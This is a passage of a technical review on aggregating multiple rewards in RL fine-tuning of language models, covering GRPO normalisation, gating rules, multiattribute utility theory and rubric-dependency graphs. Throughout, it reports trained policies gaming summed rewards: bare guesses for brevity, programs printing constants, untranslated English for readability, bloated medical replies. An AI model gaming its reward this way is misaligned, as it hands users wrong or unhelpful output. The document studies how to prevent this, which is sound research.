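Suppose the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and all four outputs in a group are wrong and one is short. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the short wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73. With a brevity weight of 0.001 it would still get +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. If one of the other outputs were correct, the rewards would be 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the short wrong answer would get −0.40. So the small weight has the intended effect only when the group contains a correct answer.

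Li and colleagues calculated how large brevity's weight can be, as a fraction of the weight on correctness, before the easy action wins. These figures are for groups of eight and attributes that no output can satisfy together (η = 0):

| Success rate ρ | No rescaling | GRPO, policy starts mostly on the intended action | GRPO, policy starts mostly on the easy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
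| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

In the last cell, even a weight of one thousandth was too large. On easy prompts, GRPO works with larger weights than the version without rescaling does. But a training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so a weight that is safe on most prompts can still fail on the rest.

### The spread of a score sets its influence

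Weights can also mislead when the scores have different spreads. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each score in a sum. If the scores are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation is

correlation of score i with the advantage = σi / σ

where σi is the standard deviation of score i and σ is that of the total. With two scores whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy learns almost entirely from the second score although the weights are equal. What matters is the *effective weight*, the nominal weight times the standard deviation.

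A pass/fail score with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the outputs pass, 0.22 when 5 percent pass and 0.10 when 99 percent pass. So an attribute has little influence on training when the policy nearly always fails it or nearly always satisfies it.

Ichihara and colleagues demonstrated this problem in machine translation. They trained small models on the sum of a translation-quality score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more than the quality score. When translating from English to Japanese, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its quality score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It did this by avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese, with one output in plain English scoring 0.99 for readability.

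Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each score separately within the group before adding, so that uncorrelated scores have equal influence. With MO-GRPO, an AI judge preferred the Llama policy's translations to the untrained model's in 68.8 percent of comparisons, against 35.6 percent with the plain sum. In translation to Chinese, 5.6 percent of outputs were in the wrong language, against 68.7 percent with the plain sum and 14.7 percent before training.

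Part of the problem was the readability score, which gave full marks to untranslated English. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, most of the difference between the plain sum and MO-GRPO disappeared. Only 1.2 percent of the plain sum's outputs were in the wrong language, and its win rate rose to 71.5 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for MO-GRPO. The researchers also note that attributes should not have equal influence when one matters more than another, such as safety compared with style.

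### Tests on mathematics and code

Li and colleagues tested the sum and a range of alternatives on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In mathematics, the primary attribute was a correct final answer. In one set of runs the auxiliary attribute was brevity, meaning fewer than 200 tokens. In another it was a final answer below zero, which imitates a flaw in a grading program, since only about 5 percent of the true answers are negative. The alternatives included:

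- *reweighting*: 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary attribute;
- the *minimum* of the two scores, which pays only if both are 1;
- a *Lagrangian* rule, which raises the auxiliary weight while fewer than half of the outputs satisfy that attribute and lowers it when more than half do;
- a *gate*, which gives auxiliary credit only to correct answers.

The table gives pass@4, the share of new problems that at least one of four attempts solves:

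| Rule | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Equal sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Reweighting | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
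| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every rule except the gate ended with policies that wrote little more than a guess, 9 tokens long in most runs. Reweighting worked in one case, negative answers with the larger model, and failed with the smaller one. When Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, the lower weights only postponed the collapse. (Their Dr. GRPO runs all used equal weights, so they don't test whether a small weight works better when nothing cancels it.)

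The Lagrangian runs are the best evidence of lock-in. Once more than half of the outputs were short, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps. The rest of training rewarded only correctness, but accuracy didn't recover. By then the policy had almost stopped writing solutions, so GRPO had few to reinforce.

A KL penalty didn't help either. At a strength of 0.01, training on the sum collapsed as before, and at 1, the policy hardly changed from the original model in accuracy or anything else. The log-sigmoid transform from *Transforming and Combining Rewards* also gave the same result as the sum. It had to, because any transform of a yes/no score is linear, and GRPO cancels the change of scale.

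The response limit probably made the brevity failures worse. These runs allowed only 512 tokens, and the untrained 4B model's outputs averaged 497, so the limit must have cut off many attempts before they reached an answer. That explains how training on the sum could triple pass@4 even though the model was only guessing. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity threshold of 512, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the sum swung between guessing and solving. Its final accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone and 0.663 for the gate. With the negative-answer reward, its accuracy matched that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 0.044.

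For program synthesis, the researchers rewarded programs for passing all their tests and for running quickly. In one setting a program had to finish within 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could do. In the other it had to finish within 3 milliseconds, which none could. They tried fewer rules here, and these are the pass@4 results for Qwen3-4B:

| Rule | Under 60 ms | Under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|
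| No training | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Equal sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.391 | 0.075 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Gate | 0.595 | 0.585 |

The policy trained on the sum learned to write programs that print a constant without reading their input. With the gate, programs ran in 434 milliseconds on average, compared with 486 under correctness alone, with no loss of accuracy.

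### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The gate that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, has one *anchor* attribute that controls the credit for all the others:

R = r_anchor × (1 + λ1·r1 + λ2·r2 + ...) / (1 + λ1 + λ2 + ...)

Each λ sets how large the bonus for an auxiliary attribute is. Their experiments use λ = 1, so a correct long answer earns 0.5, a correct short one earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing whatever its length. Here is how four rules treat the two actions in the model, again with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9:

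| Rule | Brief only | Correct only | Both | Easy action, average | Intended action, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Taking the minimum removes the reward for brevity alone, but also for correctness alone. Each action is both brief and correct with probability η, so the two actions earn the same expected reward and training does not favor the intended one.

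In the actual brevity run, the minimum did even worse than the model implies. Only 0.3 percent of the untrained 4B model's outputs were both correct and short. Training on the minimum led it to make bare guesses, which were correct and short 20.5 percent of the time, a large improvement by the minimum's own standard. But the policy trained with the gate was correct and short 33.2 percent of the time, so it would have scored higher on the minimum than the policy trained on the minimum did. Because the gate rewards long correct solutions, the policy can learn to solve problems first and shorten the solutions afterwards.

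Theorem 2 shows that with correctness as the anchor, the intended action's probability approaches 1 from any starting policy that gives all three actions some probability. This requires only that λ is positive, the intended action sometimes succeeds (ρ > 0), and η is below 1. A short wrong answer earns zero, the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive, even in a group with no correct answers, which is where a small weight fails. The theorem doesn't guarantee fast convergence, and in one unfavourable case, with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95, the model needed 1.2 million updates.

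Rewarding brevity still hurt performance under the gate. On Qwen3-4B, answers were 44 percent shorter than with correctness alone (175 tokens instead of 310), and pass@4 was 0.581 instead of 0.634. On the smaller model, 39 percent of outputs were short and wrong, compared with about 7 percent with correctness alone. Those outputs received no brevity reward under the gate, so the policy seems to have learned to write briefly on problems it could solve and then done the same on problems it couldn't.

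Li and colleagues choose the anchor without being told which attribute matters most. They train a separate copy of the model on each attribute alone for 300 steps, then pick the attribute whose copy moved least from the original model, measured by the KL divergence per token over the copy's own outputs. They reason that a shortcut usually involves text the original model would almost never write, such as the same negative number after every problem. The auxiliary copies moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness copies, so the method chose correctness every time.

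Drift measures how unusual the resulting behaviour is, not how valuable it is. Training on an attribute the model already satisfies, such as polite phrasing, would barely change the model, so that attribute could be selected as the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. Most developers know they want correct answers more than short ones, so they can choose the anchor themselves.

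The researchers also designed the auxiliary rewards for the experiments, some of them deliberately flawed, so the results don't show how often ordinary training rewards behave this way. The method needs one attribute that clearly takes priority, so it doesn't apply to cases such as helpfulness and safety, where a developer may want both. Both theorems cover only two yes/no attributes, though a test with three (correctness, brevity and a negative answer) gave similar results. In that test, the 4B model's accuracy was 0.018 under the sum, 0.452 under the gate and 0.503 with correctness alone.

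### When separate normalization helps

MO-GRPO failed in these tests despite its success in translation. Li and colleagues' two scores were each either 0 or 1, so there was no mismatch in range to correct, and dividing each score by its own spread can favor a rare shortcut. Suppose that out of eight outputs, one is wrong and negative, two are correct and positive, and five earn nothing. Under the plain sum, the three rewarded outputs all get an advantage of 1.29. With separate normalization, the negative answer gets 2.07 and the correct ones get 1.35, because fewer outputs passed the negative-answer check. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave negative answers 0.5 percent of the time and correct ones 4.9 percent, so MO-GRPO would have favored negative answers.

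*GDPO* normalizes each score in the same way, then rescales the totals across the whole batch, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The paper trained reasoning models with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. With either GRPO or GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness dropped at first. Under GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept improving, while under GRPO it started to fall again after about 400 steps. Yuan and colleagues also tried GDPO on their three scores with equal weights. Accuracy was 52.5 instead of 37.5, but still below the untrained model's 55.9.

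Separate normalization may help more when one output can easily satisfy both attributes. Theorem 1 doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but in numerical calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, Li and colleagues found that the easy action won when η was below 0.18, while at higher values the result depended on the starting policy. Many correct solutions fit within a limit of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, but far fewer fit within 200. Even after training on correctness alone, only about 23 percent of Qwen3-4B's correct answers were that short. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differ in their models, problems and response limits.

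The *GDPO* researchers found that lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, an approach they credit to earlier work. The total is correctness × (1 + brevity), which is exactly twice Li and colleagues' gate with λ = 1, so under GRPO the two rewards are equivalent. These are the results on AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems:

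| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Sum, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gate, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of the two methods improved on the untrained model's accuracy, and the margin was small for a set of 30 problems. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight steadily raised the share of answers over the limit, as expected.

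## When the attributes interact

If a short wrong answer is no better than a long wrong one, it makes sense to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. Correctness and brevity then *interact*, meaning that the value of one depends on the level of the other. Attributes can also interact in how the policy produces them. Cutting a solution short may make mistakes more likely, while checking each step can make a solution both more accurate and easier to follow. The first kind of interaction depends on what the developer wants and the second on the model and the task, so a reward can handle one well and the other badly.

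### Interaction in what the developer values

Take two yes/no attributes, and write v(1,0) for the value of an output that has only the first, v(0,1) for one that has only the second, and so on. The interaction between them is

v(1,1) − v(1,0) − v(0,1) + v(0,0).

The marginal-utility test compares the gain in reward from raising one attribute when the other is high with the gain when the other is low. The first gain minus the second is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero under every additive reward.

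Suppose a correct answer is worth 0.8, a correct and brief one is worth 1, and a wrong answer is worth nothing at any length. The interaction is 1 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 0.2. The additive reward that comes closest to these values, with the smallest total squared error over the four cases, is −0.05 + 0.9 for correctness + 0.1 for brevity:

| Output | Value to the developer | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
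| Wrong and long | 0 | −0.05 |
| Wrong and brief | 0 | 0.05 |
| Correct and long | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Correct and brief | 1 | 0.95 |

Brevity adds 0.2 to the value of a correct answer and nothing to that of a wrong one, but the additive fit adds the average, 0.1, in both cases. A brief wrong answer therefore gets 0.1 more reward than a long wrong one. No additive reward can match all four values more closely than this fit does, because the four errors, added with the same signs as in the formula above, must total 0.2 in magnitude, so at least one has a magnitude of 0.05 or more.

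The fit also depends on how often each case occurs. If correct answers are brief as often as wrong ones, the best weight for brevity is 0.18 when 90 percent of the outputs are correct and 0.02 when 10 percent are. A weight that suits one stage of training can therefore be wrong for another. Under GRPO, even a tiny weight has its full effect in groups with no correct answers.

In other cases an additive reward is too high when both attributes are present. Suppose a claim needs one supporting source, and a rubric has one item for each of two documents, either of which would be enough. The value is 0 for citing neither and 1 for citing one or both, so the interaction is −1. The best additive fit gives 0.25 for neither, 0.75 for one and 1.25 for both. The policy gets an extra 0.5 for a second citation that adds nothing, so the reward encourages padding. The policy could also use that 0.5 to offset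 a loss on another attribute.

In both examples, no sum can reproduce the developer's ranking of outputs, because the second attribute matters at only one level of the first. When the interaction is milder, a sum may reproduce the ranking but not the values. For example, the values 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 rank the four cases as a sum would, but their interaction is 0.2. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications of decision analysis justify an additive function from the ranking conditions alone, without mentioning the further assumptions about strength of preference.

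A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by redefining the attributes so that the reward is still a sum of scores but one of the scores includes the interaction. For example, adding 0.8 for a correct answer and a further 0.2 for one that is both correct and brief reproduces the values in the table exactly. This is also the gate that Li and colleagues proposed, with λ = 0.25. For the citations, a single item for "cites at least one of the two documents" would be enough.

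### A formula with one interaction constant

Decision analysts have a standard way to add interaction to a sum, known from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook. For two attributes, the *multiplicative utility function* is

U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + k·k1·k2·u1·u2

where u1 and u2 are the utilities of the separate attributes, each scaled from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant k1 is the utility of an output that is perfect on the first attribute and as bad as possible on the second, and k2 is the reverse. U has to equal 1 when both attributes are perfect, so

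k = (1 − k1 − k2) / (k1·k2).

The interaction is k·k1·k2, which equals 1 − k1 − k2. If k1 and k2 add up to less than 1, k is positive and the attributes are complements, because having both is worth more than the sum of their separate values. If they add up to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes. If they add up to 1, the function is an ordinary sum.

An analyst finds these constants by asking the decision maker about gambles. Keeney and Sicherman (1975) describe the usual question in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*. Suppose a medical reply should explain that a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L is normal, and then conclude that low potassium probably isn't causing the patient's symptoms (an example from a preprint discussed below). The developer chooses between a reply with the explanation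 but not the conclusion, and a gamble that gives both with probability p and neither otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of p, so k1 is the value of p at which the developer has no preference. If k1 is 0.5 and the conclusion without the explanation has a utility of 0.1, then k = 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, and the interaction is 0.4.

Keeney and Sicherman thought people would find these questions difficult, because they involve extreme outcomes and vary every attribute at once. The common practice was to ask one such question, for the attribute with the largest constant, and then ask about trades between two attributes at a time. Their program accepted comparisons of less extreme outcomes and solved the equations, which were tedious to solve by hand.

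The formula applies to two attributes only if each is *utility independent* of the other, meaning that preferences between gambles on one don't depend on the level of the other. Brevity fails this condition if the developer cares about it only in correct answers. Its constant k2 is then 0, and the equation for k divides by zero. The developer can still use the coefficient 1 − k1 − k2 directly, which gives 0.8·u1 + 0.2·u1·u2. The two interchangeable citations are another limiting case, where k1 and k2 both reach 1, k reaches −1, and the formula becomes u1 + u2 − u1·u2.

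### Why interaction models get large

The multiplicative function works for any number of attributes, but there is still only one k. It satisfies

1 + k = (1 + k·k1)·(1 + k·k2)· ... ·(1 + k·kK).

If each of three attributes is worth 0.2 alone, k is about 2.81, which means that any two together are worth 0.51 and all three are worth 1. The developer can't choose the value of a pair separately. Having fewer values to set makes the function practical. According to the abstract of *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, the number of assumptions to check equals the number of attributes, and each involves only trades between two attributes or gambles on one.

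With a single k, every pair of attributes must interact in the same direction, so correctness and brevity can't be complements while two citations are substitutes. *Nesting* loosens this restriction by treating a group of attributes as one attribute with its own internal function and its own k. The developer could group the two citations using a negative k, then combine that group with correctness using a positive k. Keeney and Sicherman show how to do this for a decision about Mexico City's airport. The decision had six attributes, including cost, access time, noise and capacity, and capacity was itself a group of three capacities for 1975, 1985 and 1995.

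Averages that penalise imbalance have a similar limitation. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines a model's scores in ten areas of ability using a power mean, whose exponent sets how easily strengths make up for weaknesses. GPT-5's ten scores have an ordinary average of 58 percent but a geometric mean of only 16 percent, because its score for storing long-term memories was zero, which the calculation replaces with a tiny positive number. The exponent applies equally to every attribute, so if answers were scored on correctness and brevity, a correct long answer (1, 0) and a wrong brief one (0, 1) would always tie.

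At the other extreme, a developer can allow every possible interaction. With K yes/no attributes there are 2^K possible profiles, and each needs its own value. Fixing the value of the empty profile at zero leaves the following numbers to choose:

| Attributes | Sum | Sum plus a term for each pair | Every interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |

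Rubrics often have 10 or 20 criteria, so nobody could specify the last column by hand, and fitting it to human judgements would take an enormous dataset.

*Generalised additive independence* allows interaction only within small groups of attributes, which may overlap. The value is the sum of one function per group, such as f(correct, brief) + g(citation 1, citation 2) + h(tone). With yes/no scores, these three functions have 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 entries, compared with 32 for a full table of the five attributes. The developer needs to know which attributes to group. If the grouping leaves out an interaction, the reward sets it to zero, as a fully additive reward would.

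The *Choquet integral* handles graded scores by assigning a value to each set of attributes instead of each attribute. For two scores, it multiplies the lower score by the value of having both attributes, then adds the difference between the scores multiplied by the value of the higher-scoring attribute alone. Suppose correctness alone is worth 0.8, brevity alone 0, and both together 1. An output with 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for brevity gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. With the scores swapped, it would get 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The general version needs a value for each of the 2^K sets, though a common simplification keeps only single attributes and pairs. Because the Choquet integral compares scores across attributes, they must all be on a common scale.

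### Interaction in what the policy can produce

Even if the developer's values are additive, rewarding one attribute can change how much of another the policy produces. The classic paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks. The worker's pay is a sum of measured results, and the worker's cost of effort depends on the effort put into all the tasks. The worker puts more effort into each task until the cost of a little more equals the rate of pay for that task.

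Their cost function is general, but a simple case shows how it works. Let a be accuracy and p presentation, and let the cost of producing them be

(a² + p²)/2 + d·a·p.

The cost of a little more accuracy is then a + d·p per unit. If d is positive, better presentation makes accuracy more expensive, perhaps because both need the same tokens. If d is negative, better presentation makes accuracy cheaper, as when setting out the steps clearly helps the policy notice mistakes. With weights wa and wp, the level of accuracy that maximises reward minus cost is

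a = (wa − d·wp) / (1 − d²).

Here is what happens when the weight on accuracy stays at 1 and the weight on presentation rises from 1 to 1.5:

| d | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Presentation before | Presentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 2.67 |

In every row, the reward is a sum in which accuracy and presentation are perfect substitutes. But raising the weight on presentation halves accuracy when the two compete and increases it when they support each other. At d = 0.5, a weight of 2 on presentation would reduce accuracy to zero.

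A language model doesn't bear a cost of effort, but a KL penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the penalty strength is 1, so the ideal policy reweights the original model's outputs by e^reward. Correctness has a weight of 1, and half of the original outputs are correct and half are brief. The effect of rewarding brevity depends on how often the two occur together:

| Share of original outputs both correct and brief | Accuracy, no brevity reward | Accuracy, brevity weight of 1 |
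|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 61% |
| 25% | 73% | 73% |
| 40% | 73% | 83% |

In general, a small increase in brevity's weight changes accuracy in proportion to the *covariance* of the two scores across the policy's outputs. The covariance is positive if outputs that score well on one attribute tend to score well on the other. A developer can estimate it before training by scoring a sample of outputs. The estimate applies only to the starting policy, since the covariance changes as the policy changes. It can also be misleading if the scores move together only because the scorers make the same mistakes. The covariance reflects much the same thing as η, the compatibility parameter in Li and colleagues' model, which is the chance that an output satisfies both attributes.

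Additive rewards are most likely to cause harm when each attribute is worth more alongside the other but the two are hard to produce together, as with correctness and extreme brevity in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Adding the scores gives brief wrong answers too much reward, and these were also the easiest outputs to produce. If short answers had usually been correct, the excess reward would have mattered much less, because the policy would rarely have produced a brief wrong answer for training to reinforce.

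### When one attribute can't be scored

Holmström and Milgrom were particularly interested in tasks that an employer can't measure. Tests can measure how well teachers convey basic skills, for example, but not how well they teach higher-order thinking. Assume that teachers do some of the latter anyway, and that test scores are accurate. With the cost function above, the rate of pay for test results that maximises total benefit minus the cost of effort is

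value of basic skills − d × value of higher-order thinking.

If basic skills and higher-order thinking are each worth 1 per unit, the best pay rate for test results is 0.5 when the tasks compete (d = 0.5) and 1.5 when they support each other (d = −0.5). If the tasks compete and higher-order thinking is worth 3, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer should penalise good test results even though basic skills are valuable. Similarly, a developer who can't score candour should give presentation less weight than its own value would justify if polished replies tend to be less candid, and more if they tend to be more candid.

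Their best-known result combines both kinds of interaction. A homeowner hires a contractor who can spend time on finishing quickly or on courtesy and attention to detail, and only speed is easy to measure. The job is worth nothing without some of the unmeasured work, so the two are complements in value. They compete in production because the burden on the contractor depends only on total time. The contractor enjoys working up to a certain amount of time and is willing to divide that time however the homeowner asks.

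In this situation the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Even a small bonus would lead the contractor to spend all their time on the measured task. A developer could similarly leave a measurable attribute out of the reward to protect one that nobody can score. The comparison is imperfect because a policy, unlike the contractor, has no comfortable level of work that it will divide as the developer wishes. Without a reward for either attribute, it mostly keeps the behavior it learned earlier.

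### Criteria that depend on other criteria

A rubric may contain many interactions, which have to be identified before the reward can account for them. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a language model to identify them. They define *false credit* as reward or penalty from a criterion when the condition that makes it relevant is absent. A reply might earn points for using evidence skilfully even though it states the evidence wrongly, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer even though it gives no medical advice. This can happen even if every criterion is scored correctly.

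Their method, GEAR, represents the rubric as a graph in which an arrow runs from each *parent* criterion to any *child* criterion that depends on it. Each arrow has a retention factor, λ, which is the share of the child's score that survives if the parent fails:

- a *weak prerequisite* keeps 0.6;
- a *strong prerequisite* keeps 0.2;
- an *activation* link, where the parent determines whether the child applies at all, keeps nothing.

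A judge first estimates the probability that each criterion holds. GEAR then works through the graph from parents to children, multiplying each child's probability by q + (1 − q)·λ for every parent, where q is the parent's adjusted probability. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the total of the positive weights. This is the usual rubric sum if every λ is 1. If every λ is 0 and all the judgements are yes or no, the parents act as gates, so a criterion counts only if it and all its ancestors in the graph hold.

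In the potassium example, the explanation is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion. Suppose they have equal weight and the judge is 90 percent sure that the reply contains the conclusion. The table compares GEAR with a sum and with a hard gate that ignores the conclusion if the explanation's probability is below 0.5:

| Probability of the explanation | Sum | GEAR | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
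| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The hard gate gives very different rewards for judge scores of 0.55 and 0.45, even though the gap between them may be only noise. GEAR's reward changes gradually with the judge's score. When the judge is certain about both criteria, GEAR gives 0.5 for the explanation alone, 0.1 for the conclusion alone and 1 for both, the same values as the multiplicative utility function with k = 8.

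Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on rubrics for medical conversations, writing tasks and legal cases. An 8-billion-parameter judge supplied the training scores and a 32-billion-parameter judge from the same family scored the final policies. The results below are averages over the three benchmarks and three training runs:

| Aggregation rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
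| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates, same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum, with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The gain came from having the right graph, not just from reducing some scores. With the graph's arrows randomly rearranged, the Qwen model averaged 65.6, slightly worse than with the sum. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of replies, people preferred GEAR's in 73 percent of the cases where they had a preference.

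Training on GEAR also beat training on the sum under HealthBench's official scoring, by 61.5 to 55.2, even though the medical benchmark itself adds up points for separate criteria. One possible reason is that the training judge made mistakes. If a reply fails a basic criterion, a high score on a criterion that depends on it is more likely to be wrong, and GEAR discounts that score.

Judging errors could also explain why hard gates did worse than the sum here. A language model judged the parent criteria, and a single mistake could remove the credit for everything that depended on them. A gate was the best of the combined rewards in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but there a program checked whether the answer was correct.

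Lv and colleagues measured false credit in cases where the judge thought the child criterion held but the parent didn't. On average, the child contributed 9.2 percent of the maximum positive score under the sum and 0.3 percent under GEAR, a reduction of 96.5 percent. But under GEAR, a child keeps at least 60 percent of its score when one weak prerequisite fails and at least 20 percent when one strong prerequisite fails. A reduction this large is possible only if most of the credit at stake involved activation links or several parents, so it is weak evidence about ordinary prerequisites.

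GEAR also discards legitimate credit. When the judge marked both parent and child as holding, the child kept only 27 percent of its score on average, compared with 19 percent under hard gates. In a smaller set of 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR preserved 65 percent of the legitimate credit and hard gates preserved 23 percent. The two estimates for GEAR differ so much that the share of legitimate credit it discards is uncertain.

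### What the graph costs to build

The graph depends only on the prompt and the rubric, so a developer builds it once, before training. Qwen3-8B, which is also the training judge, first labels each criterion as a core requirement, an optional extra, a penalty or a condition for other criteria. Simple rules then select pairs that might be linked. For instance, an optional extra can't be a prerequisite for a core requirement. The model decides whether each remaining pair is linked and by what type of link, and a final step removes any loops.

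An average HealthBench rubric has 11.5 criteria, or about 120 ordered pairs. The rules reduce these to 21, and about 11 links remain. For all 5,000 rubrics, the model has to classify roughly 107,000 pairs. A training run generates 313,600 responses, and with rubrics of this size the judge would have to make about 3.6 million decisions about individual criteria. After that, applying the graph adds about 4 milliseconds per response.

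Two people reviewed 180 of the graph's links and found that 92 percent were real dependencies. Of those, 87 percent had the right type. The reviewers didn't look for dependencies that the model had missed, so their review can't show how much false credit remains.

A developer who wants to keep the aggregation rule can use the same links to rewrite the criteria, for example by awarding the conclusion's points only if the reply also gives the explanation. In the results above, this achieved a little over half of GEAR's improvement over the sum. It has the same effect as replacing "brief" with "correct and brief", and the judge still has to decide in a single step whether both conditions hold.

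GEAR's links can only reduce a child criterion's contribution, and they do so when a parent fails. Lv and colleagues say the method doesn't cover alternatives, where satisfying one criterion makes another unnecessary. A rubric with separate items for two interchangeable citations would therefore still reward both.

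## Rubrics: adding criteria or requiring them together

GEAR needs a graph of which criteria depend on which. A developer can avoid building one by sorting a rubric's criteria into a few groups and giving credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it. This is a *conjunctive rule*, like the gate and the minimum rule in the mathematics experiments. The preprint *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares such a rule with the usual sum over the same criteria, so it comes closer than most experiments to isolating the effect of adding scores.

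The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions. Each question had a rubric of roughly 30 criteria, and an AI judge, Doubao-mini, decided which ones a reply met. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the trained policy on two measures. *Rubric coverage* is the score on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, under the criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score under a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which were written by practising physicians and were not used in training. These check whether the reply gets the decision right for the user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

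Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs, most of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from about 56 to 36. The average reply also grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is not to bury the referral in text.

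Two AI judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical replies, one in 66 percent and the other in 94 percent of the pairs where it reached a clear verdict.

### The same payment for every criterion

If p_i is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, w_i is the criterion's weight and W is the total weight, the expected reward under a sum is

(w1·p1 + w2·p2 + ...) / W.

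Raising p_i by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1·w_i/W, no matter how hard the criterion is or how good the rest of the reply is. If they have the same weight, a reminder to drink water adds as much reward as a correct decision about emergency care. The policy can include the reminder almost every time, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy often gets wrong. As in the effort-budget examples, the policy gains most by pursuing the points that take the least effort.

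The researchers tested this incentive before any training. They took the untrained model's replies to 300 medical cases, edited each one in a fixed way, and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns show the same edits under conjunctive rules:

| Edit | Sum | Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
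| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase shouldn't affect the reward, so changes of about a point are probably noise. When the criteria are summed, deleting the most important advice barely lowers the reward, and mentioning one extra item raises it by more than the deletion lowered it.

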